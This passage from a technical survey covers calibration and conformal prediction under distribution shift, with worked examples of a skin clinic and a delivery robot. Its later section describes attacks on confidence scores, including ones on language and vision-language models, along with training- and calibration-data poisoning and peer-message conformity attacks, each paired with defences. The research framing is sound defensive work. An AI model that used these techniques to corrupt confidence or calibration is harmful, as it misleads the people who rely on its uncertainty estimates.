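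These were small models choosing from fixed lists of answers, and a temperature of 2 is unusually high, so the size of the coverage losses may not carry over to larger systems. But a customer with black-box access may not know what numerical precision the provider uses or when it changes. Taking the largest threshold from all the settings restores coverage but makes the prediction sets larger.

### Confidence scores under shift

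Calibration also depends on conditions staying the same. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provided early large-scale evidence of this. They trained networks on images, text and online advertisements, then tested them on increasingly altered data. For two of the image collections, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They compared ordinary confidence scores with temperature scaling, ensembles and several approximate Bayesian methods, which treat the network's weights as uncertain and average over many possible values.

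With every method tested, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the data moved further from the training data. Good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked for small shifts, but its calibration error rose sharply for larger ones, and on advertising data it gave worse probabilities than no adjustment. Ensembles did best overall, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. On images unlike anything in training, most methods still gave confident predictions.

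Temperature scaling fails here because the developer fits a single correction to familiar data. Suppose that, after this correction, a model is right 90 percent of the time with an average confidence of 90 percent. If blur lowers its accuracy to 60 percent but its confidence only to 80, its confidence is 20 points too high. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of models for satellite images, found the same weakness under heavy cloud, where calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. The study found that ensembles helped only partly.

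Results for newer image models are more encouraging. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new medical scanners and different laboratory stains. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of these foundation-based models did best. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so a developer who doesn't know whether conditions will change has to compromise.

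*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models can become better calibrated under shift. They tend to be underconfident on familiar images, and distortion reduces the underconfidence or makes them slightly overconfident. If a model is right 90 percent of the time with 80 percent confidence, a shift that lowers its accuracy to 80 percent makes it calibrated even if its confidence doesn't change. Part of the improvement may therefore come from accuracy falling to the level of the model's confidence. If so, a stronger shift would make the model overconfident.

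Language models can still be badly overconfident on unfamiliar questions. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on other question sets.

| Test questions | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (same source) | 92.8 | 6.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4 | 6.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8 | 18.3 |
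| CommonsenseQA | 72.1 | 25.4 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 99 percent on ARC-Easy and 97 or 98 percent on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence hardly changed between the two datasets, while its accuracy fell by 21 points. Xie and colleagues propose a training method that keeps the model close to an earlier, less confident version of itself. With this method, the calibration error on CommonsenseQA halved to 12.5 percent, and the error on ARC-Easy was 1.7 percent.

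*CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. When trained on mathematics and tested on science and general-knowledge questions, its models had lower calibration errors than the best method that states confidence only once, but they were still clearly miscalibrated.

### Why the failure is hard to see

The doctor receives the set "psoriasis or eczema" whether coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct diagnosis, is 90 percent or 60 percent. The procedure builds each set from only the model's outputs and an old threshold, without checking the correct diagnosis, so it doesn't adjust when more sets miss it.

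A failure can look like an improvement. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, the average set shrank from 7.1 answers with matched calibration to 4.0 with mismatched calibration, and to 2.6 in the worst settings. A user would probably think the smaller sets meant the model had become more certain. The near-zero coverage on DBpedia-14 is easier to notice, because almost all the sets must have been empty.

The clinic could monitor its photographs and the sizes of its prediction sets for unusual changes. This can reveal a new camera, but not whether coverage has fallen. It can't reveal a pure concept shift. If rashes that look like eczema start to come from ringworm, the photographs, probabilities and sets all look the same as before, and only new diagnoses show the difference.

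A change in the model's settings is easier to detect because the old diagnoses are still correct. The clinic can resubmit its 99 calibration photographs and see whether the scores have changed. To detect changes in the patients or their diseases, it needs new labelled cases. Twenty cases would probably reveal a fall in coverage from 90 to 60 percent, since about 12 sets would contain the correct diagnosis instead of 18. A fall to 87 percent is much harder to detect, because even with 100 new cases, chance typically moves the observed coverage up or down by three points.

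The doctor's decisions can also hide the misses. She confirms melanoma with a biopsy, but if she follows the sets, she orders one only when the set includes melanoma. When the set wrongly leaves it out, she prescribes a cream, and the clinic may not learn of the mistake until the patient comes back.

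## Restoring coverage when the shift is known or bounded

A developer who knows something about the new conditions can often restore coverage before seeing any misses. The right method depends on whether the developer knows how much more often each kind of input now occurs, how large the shift can be, or which conditions may occur.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Suppose the delivery robot's model estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle. The developer calibrates it on 1,000 images, 100 of them taken at night. The errors are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre by day and between 0 and 2 metres at night, so the threshold for 90 percent coverage is about 0.95 metres. A customer then uses the robot equally by day and at night. Coverage is 95 percent by day, 47 percent at night and 71 percent overall.

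Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each calibration score a weight:

w(x) = frequency of input x in use / frequency of input x in calibration.

Night images get a weight of 50/10, or 5, and day images get 50/90, or 0.556. The 100 night images and the 900 day images then have the same total weight, 500. The new threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90 percent of the total. Here it is 1.6 metres, which covers every daytime error and 80 percent of the errors at night. Coverage at night remains below 90 percent because the guarantee still applies only to the average over day and night images.

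The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose the calibration cases and the new case are shuffled together. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. With the shift, each case's probability of being the new one is exactly proportional to its weight, so a night image is nine times as likely as a day image to be the new one (5/0.556 = 9).

The total also includes the weight of the new image, whose score is unknown and so treated as infinite. With 1,000 calibration images this hardly matters, since a new night image has a weight of 5 out of 1,005. With only 40, it would have 5 out of 45, or 11 percent. The calibration scores would then make up only 89 percent of the total, less than the required 90 percent, so the prediction set would contain every possible distance.

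Weighting can also make the sets smaller. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the threshold falls when easy inputs become more common. A robot that works only by day, for example, needs just 0.9 metres. For label shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues base the weights on the answers instead of the inputs. If melanoma rises from 2 to 20 percent of the skin clinic's patients, melanoma cases get a weight of 10 and all others get 0.82. Since the new patient's diagnosis is unknown, the method uses the weight of whichever condition it is testing.

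### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the threshold depend heavily on a few calibration cases. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the robot this is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 900 × 0.556²), or about 360. The random choice of calibration set typically moves coverage by 0.9 percentage points in either direction with 1,000 ordinary examples, and by 1.6 points with 360. In an experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues, weighted coverage varied about as much as ordinary coverage did with the reduced number of examples.

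The rule of thumb doesn't account for which cases the sets miss. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) derives a variance that does. All the robot's misses occur at night, and each nighttime calibration image has a weight of 5. Coverage therefore varies by about 2.1 points under this formula, as it would with only 210 ordinary examples.

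High weights matter less when they apply to very few cases. Pournaderi considers a group that makes up 0.05 percent of the calibration data but 1 percent of the cases in use, so its weight is about 21. A worst-case analysis would treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller. But the group's share of cases is well below the permitted miss rate of 5 percent, so the group can account for only some of the misses. The resulting limit on the variance is about a quarter of the worst-case limit.

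### Estimated weights and unfamiliar inputs

Developers rarely know the weights exactly, but they can estimate them from unlabelled inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). The constant of proportionality cancels when the method divides each weight by the sum of the weights.

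"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" reports a test of weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features such as the angle of the wing. The test simulated a shift by sampling some inputs more often than others, and was repeated 5,000 times. Ordinary split conformal prediction had 82.2 percent coverage, against a target of 90 percent. Weighting the calibration data to account for the shift gave 90.8 percent coverage with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated ones.

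This test was favourable because one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the simulated shift, and because the data had only five features, while a photograph has thousands of pixels. Sometimes a simple summary is enough. For example, if night images look the same in use as they did in calibration, the robot's developer needs to know only what share of the images in use are taken at night.

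Wrong weights can leave coverage too low. Pournaderi cites a result by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès that the shortfall is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. Suppose the robot's developer expects 30 percent of the images to be taken at night and uses weights of 3 and 0.778. The average error is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.222, or 0.4, so coverage can fall at most 20 percentage points below the 90 percent target, to 70 percent. With these weights, the threshold is 1.33 metres and actual coverage is 83 percent.

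No weight can correct for inputs that never occurred during calibration. If the robot meets fog for the first time, the developer has no foggy images to weight more heavily. If 5 percent of images show fog, overall coverage may fall to 0.95 × 90, or 85.5 percent, even if the weights are right for all other images. An estimated weight can hide this gap. One of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight. They capped its probabilities at 0.99 to avoid numerical problems, but this doesn't provide the missing calibration data.

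Weighting also fails if the relation between inputs and answers changes. If mud on the lens makes the robot's errors larger in the same kinds of scenes, reweighting the scenes won't help.

### A limit on the size of the shift

A developer who can't describe the shift may still be able to put an upper bound on its size. Coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. If that distance is at most 0.05, a developer who aims for 95 percent coverage will still have at least 90 percent after the shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives the general formula, in which a target of β guarantees coverage of at least max(0, β − ε) when the distance is at most ε.

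With 99 calibration examples, this means using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. But if the distance could be 0.1, the developer would have to aim for 100 percent coverage. A shift of that size could push the scores of a tenth of all cases above any finite threshold, so only a set containing every possible answer is safe.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use limits from another family, the f-divergences. These measure how far the ratio r of new to old frequencies departs from 1. For example, the chi-squared divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over the calibration distribution. If it is at most D, a target of β guarantees coverage of

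β − √(D × β × (1 − β)),

apart from a small correction for sample size. With D = 0.05, a target of about 95 percent secures 90 percent. If the true divergence is 0.2, coverage can still not fall below about 85 percent, so a moderate mistake in the limit causes a moderate loss.

To choose the limit D, Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for large groups of similar inputs with high scores. They set D high enough to give most such groups the desired coverage, because future data may differ from the calibration data as much as these groups do. They call this approach well motivated but heuristic, since the actual shift could be larger.

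They tested the method on new versions of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose creators had carefully repeated the original collection process. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 88 percent coverage instead of 95 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and 80 percent instead of 90 on the new ImageNet images. The robust sets had consistently higher coverage and weren't much larger.

A single limit on all changes can make prediction sets larger than necessary. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) gets smaller sets by treating changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and answers. The robot's developer could likewise use weights to correct for a change in the share of night images and keep a safety margin only for changes the weights don't capture.

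### Small changes everywhere and large changes in a few cases

Sensor noise may change every score slightly, while a labelling mistake may change a few scores completely. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow both at once. In their model, every score can move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the cases can change in any way at all. The safe threshold is

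(the score below which a share 1 − α + ρ of the old cases fall) + ε.

Suppose the admissions officer's errors were uniform between 0 and 1 grade point, and she expects ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02. For 90 percent coverage, she takes the 92nd percentile of the errors, 0.92, and adds 0.1, so each interval extends 1.02 points on either side of the prediction. Before the shift, 92 percent of errors were at most 0.92. Small changes can't push those errors above 1.02, and large changes can affect only 2 percent of cases, so coverage is at least 90 percent.

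Setting ε to zero gives the total variation method, which has no safe finite threshold once ρ reaches α. Setting ρ to zero allows only small changes. Unlike an f-divergence limit, this model allows scores that never occurred in calibration. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same threshold for safe planning in changed environments.

The officer needs ε in units of the score, but a developer often knows only how much the inputs may change. Converting an input change to a score change requires a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change with the input. Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimates of this constant gave very loose limits in their image experiments. They chose a value of 2 instead, which maintained coverage in every test but has not been proven valid.

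Another test used wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Some combinations of ε and ρ gave 90 percent coverage with about 7 of the 182 possible animal classes per set. Finding these combinations required measuring coverage on the new photographs, which a developer can't do without labels. Finding good values automatically remains an open problem.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, instead limit W, the average distance that scores must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Coverage then changes by at most √(2LW), where L is the highest density of the calibration scores. In the earlier grading example, where the largest error rose from 1 to 1.5, L is 1 and W is 0.25. The bound is therefore 71 percentage points, although coverage fell by 30.

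Xu and colleagues use this distance mainly as a training target. They weight the data to correct for changes in the inputs and train the model to reduce the effect of changes in the relation between inputs and answers. On six datasets, this reduced the average coverage error to 3.2 percentage points, with sets 37 percent smaller than those of a worst-case method. The method suits a user who can accept a small coverage error, but it requires retraining the model and doesn't guarantee the target coverage.

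### A list of possible conditions

Sometimes the developer knows every condition that may occur but not which one applies. For example, a company may run a language model at any of 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate a threshold for each combination and use the largest.

Whichever setting the company uses, the threshold for that setting would give at least 90 percent coverage. The largest threshold is at least as high, so its sets contain all the same answers and perhaps more. Coverage is therefore at least 90 percent at every setting on the list and for any mixture of them.

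Calibrating once on pooled data from all the settings is weaker, because it guarantees coverage only on average across them. On MMLU-Pro, pooled calibration gave 68.6 percent coverage when the models ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. The largest threshold restored coverage to the target for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark.

Using the largest threshold enlarges the sets at some settings but not others. At a temperature of 0.5 on CommonsenseQA, the sets for Qwen2.5-1.5B contained 1.85 answers on average with the largest threshold and 1.88 with the correct one. They did not grow because low temperatures already had the highest thresholds. But suppose the skin clinic's sets include answers with at least 12 percent probability at a temperature of 1, and need a cut-off of 4 percent at 0.5. Using 4 percent at both temperatures adds ringworm, at 7 percent, to the set "psoriasis,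 eczema or melanoma" at the higher temperature.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer the current setting from how many answers each threshold would let through. This needs no labels, but the inference can be wrong, so they had to reserve half of the permitted 10 percent miss rate for such errors. The sets for Qwen2.5-1.5B grew to an average of 2.65 answers, and those for Qwen2.5-3B contained nearly all five options.

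The table shows how the main methods apply to the robot, ignoring sampling error. In every row, half of the images in use were taken at night.

| What the developer knows | Threshold (metres) | Coverage in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the shift | 0.95 | 71% |
| Half of the images will come from the night | 1.60 | 90% |
| The chi-squared divergence of the scores is at most 0.85 | 1.81 | 95% |
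| The total variation distance of the scores is at most 0.2 | infinite | 100% |
| Every image comes from either day or night | 1.80 | 95% |

A threshold weighted to the exact mix gives the smallest intervals but the least protection if the mix changes again. If the robot later works only at night, the weighted threshold covers 80 percent of cases, while the largest threshold from the list still covers 90 percent. Neither guarantees coverage in fog, which is not on the list.

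### Checking the assumptions

A sceptic could object that a limit on the shift is as unverified as the error bars that depend on it. A developer who promises 90 percent coverage "if the shift is at most 0.05" has replaced a claim about how often the error bars miss the true value with a claim about how far the data have shifted, which may be no easier to check.

The objection is strongest for changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Only labelled cases from the new conditions can reveal such changes, and a developer who has enough of these cases can recalibrate instead. The limit is therefore most useful when developers lack labelled cases, which is also when it is hardest to verify. At a permitted miss rate of 1 percent, the limit on total variation also has to be below 0.01, and few developers could justify a limit that small.

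But the skin clinic can enforce some limits. If it accepts at most 5 percent of its patients from any one source, a hostile source can control only 5 percent of the cases. Even if all of those patients get wrong prediction sets, 95 percent coverage for the others keeps overall coverage at 0.95 × 95 percent, or just over 90 percent.

Assuming a limit on the shift may be better than assuming none, even if the limit turns out to be too low. Suppose a developer who wants 90 percent coverage assumes a total variation distance of at most 0.05 and therefore aims for 95 percent. If the distance is actually 0.08, coverage is still at least 87 percent, whereas aiming for 90 percent would have guaranteed only 82 percent.

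A developer can use unlabelled inputs to show that a limit on input changes is too low, by training a classifier to separate equal numbers of old and new inputs. The best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. For the robot, guessing "new" for every night image and "old" for every day image is right 70 percent of the time, so d is at least 0.4. Accuracy no better than chance is weaker evidence, because a better classifier might still find a difference. A large d also doesn't prove that coverage has fallen by as much, since the robot's score distributions are only 0.2 apart.

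The same test can check estimated weights. After the developer weights the old inputs, a classifier should no longer be able to tell them from the new ones. Pournaderi warns that the largest weight in a sample is not a reliable upper limit, because the sample may contain none of the rarest inputs.

Every candidate answer to an unlabelled input also has a score, even though the correct answer is unknown. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses these scores to estimate bounds on the loss of coverage and to choose weights that reduce it. In its experiments, these weights considerably reduced coverage errors across a range of shifts.

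Labelled monitoring measures the miss rate directly, without assuming a limit on the shift. To show with 95 percent confidence that the robot's miss rate is below 2 percent, the developer needs 149 randomly chosen cases with no misses, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. The cases must be chosen independently of the prediction sets, so the skin clinic also needs reliable diagnoses for a random sample of the patients whose sets leave out melanoma. If such labels keep arriving, the developer can keep adjusting the threshold. Until they arrive, the guarantee depends on the assumed limit, and an attacker may deliberately choose inputs that violate it.

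## Attacks on confidence scores and calibration data

A rival who wants the skin doctor to make mistakes may only need to change how much she trusts the model's diagnoses, not the diagnoses themselves. An attacker has four main targets.

| Target | What the attacker changes | What can stay the same | Measure of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | The input, or other text the model reads | The model and the threshold | Accuracy, coverage |
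| The confidence in the answer | The input | The answer and the accuracy | AUROC, errors among accepted answers |
| The size of the prediction set | The input or the training data | The leading answer and average coverage | Number of answers in the set |
| The calibration data | Calibration examples or their labels | The model and its answers | Coverage |

### Changing the answer

When an attack changes a model's answers, its prediction sets can also become less reliable. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests four language models that read messages from peers before they answer. The threshold for including an answer in a set was based on answers the models gave without such messages. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct answer, fell from 90.0 to 73.9 percent when all the peers supported the same wrong answer, and rose when they all supported the correct one.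 When the peers were wrong, coverage was 8.6 percentage points below a target of 95 percent. With a target of 99 percent there was no shortfall, but only because the sets were so large that they were almost useless. Small changes to a photograph can also lower coverage.

### Changing only the confidence

Suppose the skin model is right on 80 photographs out of 100, and its 20 wrong answers have the lowest confidence. The doctor reviews the 20 least confident cases and catches every mistake. An attacker then alters the photographs so that the wrong answers have the highest confidence. The model's diagnoses stay the same, but the doctor now reviews 20 correct ones and accepts all 20 wrong ones. Of the 80 answers she accepts, 60 are correct, or 75 percent. If she had ignored the confidence scores and accepted everything, 80 percent would have been correct.

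Galil and El-Yaniv showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) that such attacks work on image classifiers. Their attack lowers the confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. They measured the damage by the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every share of answers that a user might keep. For a network called ResNet50, this average was 7 percent before the attack, compared with the 24 percent that random confidence would give, which is the network's overall error rate. An attacker who could only query the network for labels raised the average to 46 percent, while accuracy stayed at 76 percent.

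Attackers with full access to a network needed much smaller changes. When they altered pixels by at most 0.5 percent of the brightness range, almost all of the most confident 20 percent of answers from a network called EfficientNet were wrong.

More elaborate confidence estimates were also vulnerable. Attacks raised the averaged error rate of an ensemble of five networks from 6 percent to between 29 and 38 percent. SelectiveNet, a network trained to decline doubtful cases, had an error rate of 0.7 percent on the images it accepted. A full-access attack raised this to 8.3 percent, above the 6.5 percent it would have had by accepting every image.

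Attacks that change a model's confidence but not its answers are hard to notice. A company that monitors its model's accuracy would see no change, and the alterations to the input can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because they don't have to change the answer. The main obstacle is that the attacker has to know which answers are correct, or have another accurate model to estimate this.

Some attackers can achieve their aims without knowing the correct answers. Galil and El-Yaniv describe an attacker who wants to bankrupt a lender and raises the model's confidence in every loan approval. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) considers a medical system that uses uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker with no medical knowledge could make the system uncertain about every patient.

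### Confidence in language models

Attackers can also target the confidence that language models state in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests attacks that use only the models' written outputs and alter questions and instructions while trying to preserve their meaning. The attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30 percent, and most of the defences tested were useless or made matters worse.

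But the answers often changed too, including every originally correct answer in some tests. The results show that stated confidence is fragile, but not that an attacker can control it separately from the answer. The main tests also used older models, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered images to change a model's confidence without changing a single character of its answer. They tested four models that answer questions about images, on three sets of questions, and altered each pixel by at most about 3 percent of the brightness range. They measured confidence in seven ways, including from token probabilities and with small classifiers trained on the model's internal state. In each of the twelve combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 before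 the attack and 0.09 or lower afterwards. After the attack, wrong answers therefore almost always had higher confidence than correct ones.

The attack also affected a filter that rejected answers with low confidence. In the worst case, the filter accepted 84.8 percent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In all twelve combinations, attacking the filter directly left the accepted answers less accurate than the full set of answers. Attacking a different confidence score did so in eight.

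This attacker could see the model's internals and knew which answers were correct. Without knowing the correct answers, the attacker reduced the AUROC only to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is still worse than random. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this version on just two of the seven confidence scores. The altered images had little effect on other models, so people who use a closed model are less exposed than those who use one with public weights. None of the tests covered methods that compare repeated answers, such as semantic entropy.

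A second model that checks the answers offers some protection as long as the attacker has no access to it. Its average AUROC was 0.66 on unaltered images and 0.57 on images altered to deceive the first model. When the attacker also had full access to the second model, the average AUROC fell to 0.29. Training the internal classifiers to resist the attack didn't solve the problem, because the more robust classifiers were worse at recognizing errors on ordinary images.

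### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't alter the doctor's photographs may be able to alter the model's training data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this to change the size of the prediction sets for chosen targets. The attacker could add examples to the training data without knowing its contents or the developer's model.

Poisoning 2 percent of the training data shrank the prediction sets for the target images in CIFAR-10 by 46 to 54 percent, depending on the nonconformity score. With the simplest score, their average size fell from 2.0 answers to little more than one. Most predicted labels stayed the same, and so did average coverage. With three existing defences, the sets still shrank by 24 to 49 percent. A doctor who takes a small set as a sign of an easy case would give too little attention to a case targeted this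 way.

Average coverage still holds because the rank argument doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. But *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) points out that an attacker who knows the calibration examples could break this guarantee by poisoning the training data so that the model does unusually well on those examples. The threshold would then be too low for new patients, as if the developer had calibrated on the training data.

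### Poisoned calibration data

Altering the calibration data directly affects the threshold. Suppose a clinic has n = 999 calibration photographs and α = 0.1, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If an attacker replaces the 20 highest-scoring photographs with very easy ones that get the lowest scores, the score that was 880th becomes the 900th. Coverage falls from 90 to 88 percent, and the prediction sets become smaller.

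No other choice of 20 replacements can lower average coverage further, because each one moves the threshold down by at most one rank. In general, k replacements lower coverage by at most k/(n+1). The loss is small for a clinic with 999 photographs, but 20 replacements among only 99 could reduce coverage to 70 percent.

As with other shifts, the loss matters most when the permitted miss rate is small. If the delivery robot's developer uses 999 examples and permits a miss rate of 1 percent, an attacker who replaces 20 of them can raise the actual rate to 3 percent, above the 2 percent at which the robot should stop.

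The simplest defence is to use a higher threshold. If up to 20 of the clinic's 999 points may be false, the 920th smallest score is safe:

1. At least 920 of the observed scores are no higher than this threshold, and at most 20 of them are false, so at least 900 genuine scores are no higher than it.
2. The threshold is therefore at least as high as the 900th smallest genuine score, which already gives 90 percent coverage.

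The general rule is to take the score with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ + k. This works even if the attacker has seen all the genuine data, as long as the new patients are like the genuine calibration patients. The clinic has to limit the number of false points, for example by capping how many photographs it accepts from any one source, but it doesn't have to find them.

The same counting works if the attacker adds or removes points instead of replacing them. If the attacker may have added up to 20 of the 999 observed points, the 902nd smallest score is enough. If the attacker may have deleted up to 20 points from a larger set, leaving 999, the clinic needs the 918th smallest.

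This defence makes the prediction sets larger. If nobody has altered the data, the 920th score gives 92 percent coverage instead of 90. An attacker who wants large sets could replace the 20 easiest photographs with very hard ones, which would raise coverage to 94 percent. The defence also stops working when the share of false points reaches about α. The robot's developer, who starts from the 990th score, can allow for at most nine false points, because allowing for ten would require a 1,000th score and there are only 999.

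### Limits on each altered point

The counting rule assumes that the genuine score behind a false point could be anything. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) get lower safe thresholds by also assuming limits on what the attacker can do to each point.

Suppose the attacker can change labels but not inputs. The robot's model chooses between "clear" and "obstacle", and its threshold admits every answer with a probability of at least 30 percent. If the model gives an image 60 percent for "clear" and 40 percent for "obstacle", both answers pass, so changing the label can't move the score across the threshold. If it gives another image 95 percent for "clear" and 5 percent for "obstacle", only "clear" passes, so a false label could make the observed score 0.05 when the genuine score is 0.95.

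The method considers every way that up to k labels could be false and uses the highest threshold that any of these cases allows. An ordinary optimization program can find this threshold in a few minutes. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| False labels allowed for | Ordinary coverage under attack | Robust coverage under attack | Average robust set size without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
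| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Protection against two false labels increased the average set size by about 15 percent. When there was no attack, it also raised coverage to 92.3 percent, more than the user had asked for.

Zargarbashi and colleagues treat altered images similarly. They add random noise to the inputs, which limits how much a small change to an image can affect its average score. This limit gives each calibration image a range that must contain its genuine score, and they again look for the highest possible threshold.

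This protection can hold even if the attacker has altered every calibration image, a case in which the counting rule is useless. When the attacker could change each image by a distance of up to 0.12 (the square root of the summed squared changes to its pixel values), the sets contained 3.17 of the ten classes on average. At a distance of 0.25 they contained 7.32, too many to be of much use. If the attacker could alter only three images, the averages at these two distances were 1.84 and 1.76. The guarantees depend on how many images the attacker can alter and how much each can change, and they don't cover attackers who add or delete examples.

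### Dividing the data and taking a vote

Scholten and Günnemann want to protect each prediction set, not just average coverage. They divide the calibration data into separate parts and calculate a threshold from each. Each threshold produces a prediction set for a new image, and the final set includes only answers that appear in enough of these sets. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on the example's content, so adding, deleting or relabelling one example affects only one part.

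In their main test, they divided 1,000 CIFAR-10 calibration images into 22 parts, each of which produced a set of answers. With a target of 90 percent, their rule keeps an answer in the final set only if it appears in at least 18 of the 22 sets. If all 22 contain it, an attacker who alters four calibration points can remove it from at most four sets, so it stays in the final set. Altering a fifth point could remove it. More than 93 percent of the final sets provably couldn't lose an answer when the attacker altered up to four points.

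Adding an answer is harder because it needs so many votes. If an answer appears in only two of the 22 sets, altering 15 points can raise its total to at most 17, which isn't enough. More than 87 percent of the sets provably couldn't gain an answer with 15 points altered. Coverage without an attack was 90.2 percent. The sets contained 0.94 answers on average, so some must have been empty and had no answer to lose.

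The paper's proof of 90 percent coverage has a gap because it treats the 22 votes as independent. They all concern the same image, so all 22 sets may miss the true answer if the image is unusually hard. Without independence, a simple argument guarantees only 56 percent coverage. On average at most 2.2 of the 22 sets miss the true answer, and the final set misses it only if at least five do, which can happen in at most 2.2/5, or 44 percent, of cases. The measured coverage of 90.2 percent is reassuring for this dataset, but the proof doesn't establish 90 percent coverage in general.

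The counting rule is therefore the better choice for average coverage. With 1,000 calibration images and a single threshold, replacing four points lowers coverage by at most 0.4 percentage points, even if the developer does nothing. Voting also needs more data. Each part must have at least nine examples at α = 0.1 and 99 at α = 0.01, so 22 parts need at least 198 and 2,178 examples, respectively.

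Dividing the data is more useful against poisoned training data, which can change every score at once. Scholten and Günnemann train 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and base the score on how many of them choose each answer. With four poisoned training points, more than 34 percent of the prediction sets provably couldn't lose an answer, but the sets grew to an average of 3.18 answers, which is a serious drawback. With three poisoned points in each of the training and calibration data, 31 percent of the sets had the same guarantee. The method works worse when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, dividing the training data into ten parts reduced each classifier's accuracy from at least 70 percent to about 30 percent, and the average set contained more than 42 of the 100 classes.

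### Calibration data from several institutions

Hospitals can calibrate a shared model without sharing patient records if each sends a summary of its nonconformity scores to a central server, but the server can't check whether the summaries are true. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence against false summaries from some of the hospitals.

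Each hospital's summary lists the share of its scores that falls in each of several ranges. The server measures how far each summary is from its nearest neighbours, excludes the hospitals whose summaries are furthest away, and calculates the threshold from the rest. A dishonest hospital can avoid exclusion by sending a summary close to the honest ones, but that summary then has little effect on the threshold.

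The proof requires honest hospitals to outnumber dishonest ones. The guaranteed coverage falls short of the target by several terms, and one of them is proportional to

σ / (1 − τ),

where σ is the largest difference between the score distributions of two honest hospitals and τ is the number of dishonest hospitals divided by the number of honest ones. If two out of ten hospitals are dishonest, τ is 2/8 and σ is multiplied by 1.33. If four are dishonest, τ is 4/6 and σ is multiplied by 3. Another term shrinks as the honest hospitals contribute more data.

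The guarantee is therefore strongest when the honest hospitals have similar patients. If an honest hospital treats many people with old phones, its scores may be so unusual that the server excludes it. The threshold would then be too low for those patients.

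## Guaranteed coverage under perturbed inputs from queries alone

Defences against false calibration data assume that each new photograph is genuine. Suppose instead that the skin clinic's calibration photographs are sound, but a rival slightly alters the photographs that patients send in for diagnosis. The clinic wants its prediction sets to keep 90 percent coverage under any alteration within a stated limit. The clinic can only send inputs to the model and read the probabilities it returns.

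For images, the limit is usually a distance r, measured in the same way as for altered calibration images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If X is the unaltered photograph, the clinic needs sets that satisfy

P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ within distance r of X) ≥ 1 − α.

The clinic sees only the altered photograph x̃, but the original X must still be exchangeable with the calibration photographs. The guarantee therefore covers a rival who alters photographs, but not one who chooses which patients to refer.

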